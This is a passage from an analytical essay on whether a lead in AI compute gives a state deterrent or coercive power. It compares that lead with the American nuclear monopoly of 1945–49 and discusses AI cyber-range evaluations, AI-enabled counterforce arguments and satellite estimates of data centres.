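These are raw percentages, and nuclear states may have picked harder fights. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore allowed for the balance of conventional forces, the history between the two states, what was at stake and whether the challenger had made a show of force. The estimated probability of success was then 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for non-nuclear ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence therefore gives no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though it does not show that they make threats less effective. Being the only side with nuclear weapons did not help either. The United States threatened force but could not get North Korea to release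 the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release American diplomats in 1979.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing things. A state that wants a disputed province gains nothing by irradiating it, and the diplomatic damage from using a nuclear weapon would outweigh almost anything a challenger demands. A state defending its own existence has much more at stake, so its threat is easier to believe. In an earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the two scholars accepted that nuclear weapons may well deter even though they do not seem to compel.

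Critics have challenged the study on several grounds. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called the earlier article "less than careful social science research" and defended the established database he had used. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in that database contain no coercive threat. Kyle Beardsley, in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, objected that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison. He also thought some results might depend on arbitrary decisions about which side to call the challenger, and gave the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example.

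A more basic problem is that very few of the 49 nuclear challengers threatened to use nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found only ten such threats since 1945, of which about 30% succeeded. They explain the mixed record by selection. A government that fears nuclear weapons can give way before a crisis becomes serious, so the governments that remain are the stubborn ones. The exception is a target that did not expect the nuclear threat and has to take it into account all at once. Their main example is Japan in August 1945. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps the distinction between expected and surprise threats.

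Japan's surprise at the atomic bomb suggests that a new technology may have its greatest power over rivals before they have adjusted to it. But Japan is a poor model for peaceful coercion, because it surrendered only after the United States had destroyed two of its cities with atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had entered the war against it in the same week.

These disputes mostly concern compellence. They give little support to the hope that a technological lead will let a state dictate terms, as some proponents of a compute lead want the United States to do with China. They provide much less evidence about deterrence, because a government that quietly abandons a plan creates no crisis for researchers to count. To judge whether a lead deterred a rival, historians have to identify actions the rival did not take and work out why.

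### Four years of monopoly

From August 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This monopoly on a decisive new weapon is the closest parallel in nuclear history to a large technological lead. If technology alone had been enough to deter a rival, Stalin should have been very easy to deter in those years.

The American arsenal was weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. Its size was so secret that Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500 (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Historians still use different figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures than *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, political scientist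 Paul Avey's chapter on Soviet behavior during the monopoly.

| Year | Warheads (Avey) | Warheads (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to Avey's figures, the entire American arsenal in 1949 had an explosive power of about 4 million tons of TNT, less than a third the power of a single device tested in 1954.

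Getting the bombs to their targets was harder than making them. Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry one, all in a single unit based in New Mexico. They could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad. A team of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 the available teams could prepare two a day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command later that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no bomber crew hit its target. They typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy the target.

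The Soviet Union, meanwhile, held Western Europe hostage with an army of about 175 divisions, which could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilising. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western allies could muster about ten. American officials thought that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in roughly six months, and some estimates were as short as two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee whether nuclear bombing could prevent this. The committee reported in May 1949 that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, American planners expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union and then fight their way back into Europe, as they had in 1944.

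During the American monopoly, nuclear weapons could do terrible but limited harm, and the Soviet Union could do terrible harm in return without any of its own. The monopoly gave the United States its greatest advantage, but it met the conditions of nuclear deterrence less well than the later arsenals did. Nuclear weapons became decisive because each side built more bombs, more powerful ones, and bombers and missiles that could reliably deliver them.

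### What the monopoly deterred

Stalin took the bomb seriously. He dismissed it in public, partly to show that he was not afraid, but called it a "powerful thing" in private. He set up a crash programme to build his own on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

Stalin was also careful to avoid a fight with the United States. When President Harry Truman refused him an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near the northern island of Hokkaido. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date but left within about two months, after Iran had complained to the United Nations. That August, Moscow demanded changes to the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved some forces nearby, but dropped the matter after Turkey, backed by the United States and Britain, refused. Stalin gave the Greek Communists little help and until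 1947 told the French and Italian Communists to cooperate with coalition governments.

Avey attributes part of this restraint to the American monopoly. He has good evidence that Soviet leaders expected any war with the United States to become nuclear. But they had other reasons to be cautious. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people, the American economy was several times larger, and Stalin considered Greece part of the Western sphere. We can't be sure whether Stalin would have kept his troops in Iran in 1946 if the United States had not had the bomb.

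Holloway finds that the bomb also made Stalin stubborn. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped their new weapon would make the Soviet delegation easier to deal with. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he told his delegation to hold firm. The monopoly may therefore have helped deter him from starting a war but hurt compellence by making him less willing to compromise over anything else.

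The Berlin blockade is the hardest case for the view that the American monopoly deterred the Soviet Union. The Western powers were turning their occupation zones in Germany into a new state tied to Western Europe, and in June 1948 they introduced a new currency there. On 24 June the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes to the western half of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin did this even though Soviet scientists were getting close to a bomb and he could have waited until he was able to retaliate in kind.

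Stalin went ahead with the blockade because waiting looked worse. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and nearly destroyed it, and he feared a revived Germany allied with the United States. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war. The Western plans for Germany had raised G in the inequality by making it look so much worse to do nothing.

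Stalin also kept q low by limiting what he did. To break the blockade by force, the Americans would have had to fire the first shot. They supplied the city by air instead, and Soviet forces left the airlift largely alone. Soviet forces could have jammed the radars that guided the aircraft, but their officers kept helping Western controllers manage the air routes. The Soviet Union also let West Berliners buy food and coal from its zone, and American intelligence concluded in October 1948 that this trade still met most of the city's needs. The airlift succeeded, and in May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers.

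Truman had sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948 as a reminder of the bomb, though none of them could carry one. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin, even though such evidence would help his argument. He infers that they did from their general fear of the bomb and from their behavior. Many Soviet records are unavailable, and Stalin may have been trying to mislead the Western diplomats he spoke to.

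The Berlin blockade is consistent with the monopoly having a real but narrow effect. The monopoly may well have helped to prevent a war, but it did not prevent a serious challenge short of war, because Stalin could find a form of pressure that Truman was unlikely to answer with nuclear weapons. It also did not stop the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Communist victory in China in 1949. In both countries, the Soviet Union's allies could win without Soviet troops attacking anyone.

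The American monopoly did nothing to keep the Soviet Union from building the bomb. It was the main reason for Stalin's crash programme, and he told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". This failure is directly relevant to hopes that a compute lead will persuade China to stop competing. The monopoly failed partly because the United States never told Stalin to stop or face attack, but such a threat might have made the bomb seem even more necessary. After the Soviet test, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the Soviet Union might have had a bomb "tested" on it. A leader who believed that would not have felt safe giving up the programme, and by then espionage had made it much easier to continue.

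In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly, the Soviet leadership told North Korea's Kim Il Sung not to invade the South. On 30 January 1950 Stalin let Kim know that he was willing to help. Holloway doubts that the end of the monopoly explains this change, because the Soviet Union produced enough plutonium for its second and third bombs only in November and December 1949, hardly enough to change the balance. He thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more, since Chinese forces could now help Kim.

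Such ambiguity is normal in this field. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) attributes scholars' limited knowledge of how nuclear weapons affect American policy to severe problems of method, as well as difficulties of language and moral judgement. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have variously found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on the outcomes of crises. It argues that the findings differ because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the answer depends on which crises a researcher includes.

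### A wasting asset

The Soviet test came 20 months later than Moscow had planned, but several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had thought likely. American and British weather aircraft detected it by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* adds that the test surprised even the people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

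Some Americans had wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. At the beginning of 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust build nuclear weapons, and would destroy that country's means of making them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace. The head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. Truman said in a broadcast that September that the United States did not believe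 in preventive war.

The National Security Council's *A Report to the President Pursuant to the President's Directive* (April 1950), better known as NSC 68, warned that by 1954 or 1955 Soviet forces could launch a surprise nuclear attack on America. The report, drafted by a team led by the State Department official Paul Nitze, called for a rapid build-up of all American forces. It rejected the preventive war that some people wanted once the American monopoly had ended, partly because many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Its practical objection was at least as strong: it predicted that nuclear bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. Even during the monopoly, America's nuclear weapons had not been enough to win such a war.

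The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that anxiety about the shifting nuclear balance shaped American policy for years. After 1949, many officials saw nuclear superiority as a "wasting asset" that would lose its value whether or not the country used it. A country with such an asset has a reason to use it early, by forcing a settlement or even a war while the odds are good. Trachtenberg shows that preventive war was a more respectable idea in Washington than later generations liked to remember, and that Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, might have pursued a much tougher policy with the forces to support it.

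The forces took about two years to build, and by then the chance was slipping away. In 1953 Eisenhower still wondered in a private memorandum whether the United States might one day have a duty to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war in late 1954. According to Trachtenberg, the United States did little more in practice throughout this period than defend the status quo.

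It did so while its lead in warheads was growing fast. Gartner counts 235 American warheads in 1949 and 549 in 1951, when the Soviet Union had only a few dozen. Yet American officials thought their position was getting worse, because they were worried about how soon the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to destroy American cities.

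## Whether more compute produces a military threat

American officials counting warheads in 1951 had a fair idea of what each one could do to a city, but a chip does no damage by itself. A lead in chips threatens a rival only after several steps, and it can shrink at each one. First, someone must use the chips to train a powerful model or to run many copies of one. The model must then be good at something of military value, such as finding flaws in enemy software or spotting missile launchers in satellite pictures. Finally, an armed force or intelligence agency must turn that ability into something it can use.

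### How many chips are enough

Barath Harithas, a former fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), doubts that national totals of chips mean much. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, he projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China's total included about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei, but not smuggled chips or any that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap in processing power was wider than the gap in numbers because the American chips were better.

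Harithas judges China's chip supply by whether it is enough for at least one Chinese company to match the best American models. The leading American training run he mentions, by Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis, used about 100,000 GPUs. China could match that with a small part of its stock, even if it needed two or three of its own chips for each American one. Harithas thinks it could probably keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, and perhaps to a million. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which does not require parity either.

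The comparison fails over time because old warheads keep their power, while the number of chips needed has kept rising. Harithas writes that OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 GPUs for the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and that a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. He concludes that China's mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips will eventually fall short.

How fast China's need for compute grows depends on what it wants the compute for. If it wants to match the best American model, it needs more chips whenever American companies build a bigger cluster. If it only wants a model that can break into a power company's network, its need stays the same, or falls as developers learn to do more with less compute. So Huang's claim that China already has enough compute could be true for some dangerous uses even if China doesn't have enough to match the best American model.

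RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues the opposite, that the real American advantage is total compute. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, agrees that China can train competitive models. It compares compute to factories. A company with one production line can make an excellent product, but a competitor with ten factories can make far more of it at a lower cost and has room to experiment. RAND also compares AI systems to remote employees. The country with more compute can put more of them to work on drug discovery, logistics, industrial robots and further AI research.

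RAND put the American share of the compute it compared at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one, though elsewhere in the same commentary it gives a ratio of roughly ten to one. Harithas's chip count gives three to one. The estimates differ partly because he counted chips of unequal speed as equal. RAND also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025. That prediction overestimated China's progress if Chhabra's July 2026 estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead was right.

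RAND is writing mainly about economic power. The military value of extra AI workers depends on the job. Some jobs are endless, such as watching every road in western China. An intelligence agency can use more AI analysts for this, but only up to a point, because if its satellites photograph a valley once an hour, adding analysts will not produce more photographs. Other jobs need only one success. Once a model has found a way into a network or a better shape for a propeller, more copies are not needed to find it again. A lead in total compute is therefore most threatening where the work is endless and the other inputs are plentiful. Searching for flaws in software comes closer to this than almost any other military work.

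### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can carry out such attacks. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of around 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. A complete attack takes 32 steps.

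Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be luck. But AISI also reported that the newer version completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system and which no model had completed before. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, according to an AISI statement quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

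These tests also support the first premise, that more compute brings more capability. AISI let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, in each attempt on The Last Ones. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI found that lifting the token limit would raise success rates too high for it to measure the models' abilities reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Extra compute also allows more attempts. If a model succeeds three times in ten and each attempt is independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

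Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a clumsy failure alerts the people who run the network, and they may fix the flaw before the next try. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms, and that each attack begins after the attacker has gained its first access to the network. The testers also told the models explicitly to attack. The results therefore show that frontier models can complete a long attack on a weakly defended network, but not whether they could get into the Chinese navy's networks or stay there unnoticed for a year.

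To hold a state at risk, a hacker would need to threaten harm that its leaders could not bear. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. No government would change a policy on national survival for fear of an attack on that scale. A government that could shut down electricity, payments and water across China for weeks would pose a far more frightening threat. A great deal of compute would help it do this, because it would have to gain and keep access to thousands of networks at once. Nobody has carried out such an attack, so the Chinese government would have to guess how much damage it would do and how long repairs would take.

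In the inequality q × C > G, a cyberattack therefore has a smaller and much less certain C than a nuclear strike, so the threat has to be more believable to deter a rival as well. A cyberattack is also hard to keep in reserve, because defenders routinely fix flaws without knowing that an enemy was relying on them, and a government that names its target gives them a reason to look for flaws there first.

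A rival with less compute could also make this threat. A hundred million tokens is a small job for a modern data centre, so a country with a tenth of America's compute could run a great many such attacks once it had a model of similar quality. The United States might attack more networks at once, but it also has a great many of its own that could be attacked. AI hacking looks more likely to leave both countries exposed than to let the one with more chips dictate to the other.

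### A disarming strike

A country that could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were fired would have a much larger threat. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make such a counterforce strike possible by the mid-2030s. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that the attacker would have to do at the same time:

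1. Stop the rival from launching its missiles on warning of an attack. Submarines close to the coast could fire missiles that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and hacking could delay or confuse the rival's warning systems.
2. Find and destroy the rival's submarines. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them.
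3. Find and destroy mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles in Russia and China. The same radar satellites could look for them.
4. Destroy every missile silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down whatever survives, using tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit.
6. Overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons. With more accurate missiles, the attacker could use much smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks the deaths might number in the tens of thousands instead of the millions.

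In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale examines the most favourable case for the attacker, a surprise attack in peacetime. At such times Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea. The rival's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response, but the first missiles could arrive in less than ten. Pimpale assumes AI systems short of superintelligence that do most programming and nearly all office work that needs little expertise, and do it faster than people.

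Pimpale argues that nobody has met the six requirements because doing so at the necessary scale would cost too much. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, and 21% or 22% on finance, legal work, sales and other administration. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for making and launching rockets, which involves manual labour and materials as well as engineering.

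By these figures, even if AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of what they spend now, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach Pimpale's factor of ten, AI would have to make manufacturing far cheaper too. Pimpale thinks it can, because the price of aerospace parts consists largely of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But much of that saving would come from buying thousands of star trackers instead of a handful, and a rich government could do that without better AI.

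The arithmetic for missile defence has a similar gap. Pimpale assumes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, then supposes that AI has cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. His own tenfold reduction would cut it only to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and one interceptor per missile is not enough. Pimpale gives current American interceptors a 55% chance of hitting, so an attacker would have to fire six to be 99% sure of stopping a single retaliatory missile. Better interceptors would reduce that number, and the attacker would have to stop only the missiles that survived its first strike. Still, a tenfold reduction doesn't clearly give the attacker the cost advantage.

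Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working first-strike force. He doesn't specify how big the lead must be, but he puts the current American lead at seven months. If China reached the same level of AI seven months later, it would have most of those two to five years to prepare its defences with AI as good as the United States had at the start. The argument therefore holds only if the lead widens. Pimpale thinks it might, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. He is unsure whether the United States or China would end up ahead, since China has more of the industry needed to build chips and power data centres.

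Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are much more sceptical. They explained why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. This was seven months before Pimpale's article, so they were not responding to him, but they discussed most of the same technologies.

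Their first objection is that physics makes submarines hard to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks almost all radio and radar waves. Navies mostly have to listen instead, but modern submarines are very quiet and growing ship traffic is making the oceans louder. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but he thinks this has limits. Underwater drones can't operate for long, and they can't communicate far without revealing themselves. The satellites Pimpale describes avoid some of these problems by looking for wakes on the surface, but he accepts that they could reveal a submarine's position only temporarily and that only drones could follow it.

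The defender can also respond. China could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads or drive its trucks faster. Pimpale expects a country with stronger AI to overcome each countermeasure more quickly than its rival can invent the next. Winter-Levy answers that many countermeasures are crude. Hanging a net over a road costs very little and doesn't require advanced AI. Pimpale's argument depends on making attack cheaper relative to defence, so cheap ways of hiding are a serious problem for it.

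Winter-Levy and Lalwani's best objection is that no government can be certain a first strike would work, because it cannot rehearse one against the real target. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing that a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads. If a strike destroyed 95% of them, about 31 would survive, and if American defences stopped nine out of ten of those, about three would get through.

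The Cold War offers a partial test. Winter-Levy says the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale says a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. American leaders never used this advantage to attack, and the Soviet Union did not give up its interests because of it. One reason may be that neither side could be sure how well an attack would work.

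A country would also struggle to get political benefit from a first-strike force. Pimpale recognises that if the country kept the force secret, its rival would not know about the threat, and the country could gain only by attacking. If it revealed the force, the rival might give in without a fight, but would also start work on countermeasures. The threat would be weak compared with that of an old-fashioned warhead, because the rival would have several years to make the force obsolete.

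These objections matter mainly to the attacker. An American president would need to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would work before ordering it, but a much smaller chance of success might frighten a Chinese leader, who would lose everything if it worked. So a capability too unreliable to use could still change China's behavior.

### What Chinese military researchers fear

In November 2026 Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons, which also drew on interviews with experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing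 thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said that America's lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. These accounts are some of the best evidence that people in China connect a compute lead to a military danger.

The review is evidence of what Chinese military researchers believe. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review does not show that AI can already find Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at military institutes may also have reasons to stress a foreign threat, such as winning funding for their own projects, and some may be repeating what Americans have written.

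Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States has for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a scenario, and nobody has timed such a decision. Clubic explains that AI would change the information that reaches decision-makers before the order to fire. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told Buckley that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to judge whether they need to launch.

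If these fears have influenced the Chinese government, they have not obviously made it more restrained. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and forecasters widely expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. A commission that advises Congress said in November that the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips. The force that controls most of China's nuclear missiles is studying how AI could help those missiles get past enemy defences. This resembles Stalin's response to the American nuclear monopoly.

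But AI may have had little to do with the new warheads. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. The force of the 1980s was built against the Soviet Union, and today's is being built against the United States. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the expansion began before Washington restricted sales of AI chips in 2022. China's test of a submarine-launched missile in July 2026 is equally ambiguous. Several reports treat it as part of China's effort to spread out its nuclear forces, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) says the missile was probably a JL-2, which can't reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with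 a longer-range model.

Chinese experts were also discussing these dangers before the current generation of AI models existed. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese articles from 2020 and 2021 on the risks AI creates for nuclear systems, some of which speculated that countries would use AI to find weaknesses in each other's nuclear systems while repairing their own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks governments take when they add AI to nuclear systems. A government that expects its rival's AI to improve might give computers a larger role in warning of an attack years before the improvement arrives.

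This fear gives a compute lead some influence over a rival, but fear deters a rival only if it depends on what the rival does. Nothing in the accounts of Buckley's review suggests that Chinese researchers expect the United States to hold back its AI if China leaves Taiwan alone. They seem to fear a first strike whatever China does. In the inequality, their fear raises r, the chance of being attacked even after complying, at least as much as it raises q.

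### How long armed forces take to adopt AI

Most research on military innovation suggests that armed forces take years to adopt a new capability, whereas Anthropic claims that a government can field a new AI capability within weeks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed of adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. In one of his main cases, the aircraft carrier, Britain built the first carriers during the First World War, but its navy long treated them mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as the centre of a fleet, with new tactics, training and careers for officers who flew, and by 1942 they were far ahead of the British navy.

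Under Horowitz's theory, the value of a compute lead depends on how much the armed forces must change to use AI. If using AI requires a thorough reorganisation, an early start is worth little unless the armed forces are willing to change, but a country that does change may keep its advantage for a long time because others find the reorganisation hard to copy. If AI comes ready-made from commercial companies and fits into existing units, rivals can adopt it quickly too. Horowitz himself, in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, expected military AI to spread faster if it stayed close to civilian products.

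Jeffrey Ding, who compares AI with electricity, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than from inventing it first. Spreading it takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers. This partly supports RAND, because a country with plenty of compute can let more companies use AI, but the compute is wasted if those companies don't know what to do with it. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so the spread of AI through industry could help the United States more than its chips do.

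Winter-Levy argued that nuclear forces would also be slow to adopt new technology. Even if the technology changed overnight, a government would have to test it, rewrite its military doctrine and get it through the bureaucracy, and it would move slowly where a mistake could start a nuclear war. Submarine-hunting drones and orbital interceptors would take even longer because the government would also have to build and launch them.

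Slow adoption doesn't automatically cancel a lead, since the rival has to go through it as well. Suppose the leader's models are M months ahead, the leader takes A months to turn a new model into a military capability, and the rival takes B months. The leader then has the capability first by

M + (B − A) months.

If the American lead in models is seven months and both countries take five years to adopt them, the United States gets each new capability seven months before China. If China needs only four years, it gets there five months before the United States. If instead the United States needs only four years, its advantage grows to 19 months. A year's difference in adoption time therefore matters more than the lead in models, and adding chips does little to change that difference. The formula also assumes that both countries want the same capability, but China might prefer to work on countermeasures.

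The delay is shortest where the new software does a job that an organisation already does with equipment it already has. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video. American forces were using Project Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, in operations before the Pentagon decided to make it a formal programme of record, a status that usually gives a system a stable place in the budget. CSET's page for *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) mentions that decision. Hackers can move even faster, because a small team can try a new model on the day it becomes available.

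A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter in hacking and in analyzing intelligence that a country already collects. Winter-Levy warns that better analysis could suddenly make a country better at finding missiles, without any new satellites or sensors for the other side to notice. That would help an attacker who wanted surprise, but it would be much less useful for deterrence, because the rival might never know that anything had changed.

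## Whether a rival can see the lead and believe the threat

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but it tells nobody. Because the machine is secret, it doesn't deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack, which sets it off. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real-world problem. Many modern weapons work only while they are secret, but a secret weapon can't influence an enemy who doesn't know about it.

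A compute lead is partly hidden from rivals. Anyone with satellite pictures can find the large data centres, but not what the models inside can do or who is using them.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the growth of AI, tracks 99 AI data centres that together have enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch estimates that it can draw 1,246 megawatts and has the processing power of about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a common unit.

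Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders make such estimates. AI chips produce so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to go outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that works out how much electricity the computers use. It then infers the number of chips from the types the owner was probably buying at the time. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It has also made larger mistakes, as when its analysts took the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building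 of that size.

Customs records are a second source of evidence about the lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with domestic production figures and reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

A data centre's electricity supply is easier to observe than its processing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for its computers and processing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch's analysts used signs such as blurred fan blades in satellite images and cars parked outside to judge that the buildings were running. By these figures the site has about 14% of Colossus 2's electricity supply but only 5.5% of its processing power, largely because Huawei's chips do less with the same electricity. An observer who compared only electricity supplies would badly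 underestimate the American lead.

Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. It covered about 15% when it began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Small sites are easy to miss, and some large buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

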